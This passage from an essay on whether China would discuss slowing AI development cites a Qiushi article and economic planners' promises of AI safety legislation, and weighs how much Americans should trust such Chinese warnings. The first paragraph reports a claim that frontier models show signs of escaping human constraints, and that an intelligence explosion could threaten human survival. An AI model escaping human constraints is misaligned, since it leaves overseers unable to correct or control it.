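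Two months later Qiushi (November 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month China's economic planners promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, according to "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (ifeng, November 2026). These statements make it harder to assume that Beijing would refuse to discuss a slowdown, though they don't show that it would accept one, since a government can fear a technology and still hurry to build it.

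Nobody could plausibly call Burnham or the editors of *Qiushi* effective altruists, so Americans have no reason to ignore them on that ground. An American official could still distrust a Chinese warning, because Beijing would gain if fear of AI slowed the United States. That suspicion is sensible for anything Chinese diplomats say abroad, but weaker for an essay in a journal that the Party publishes for its own officials.
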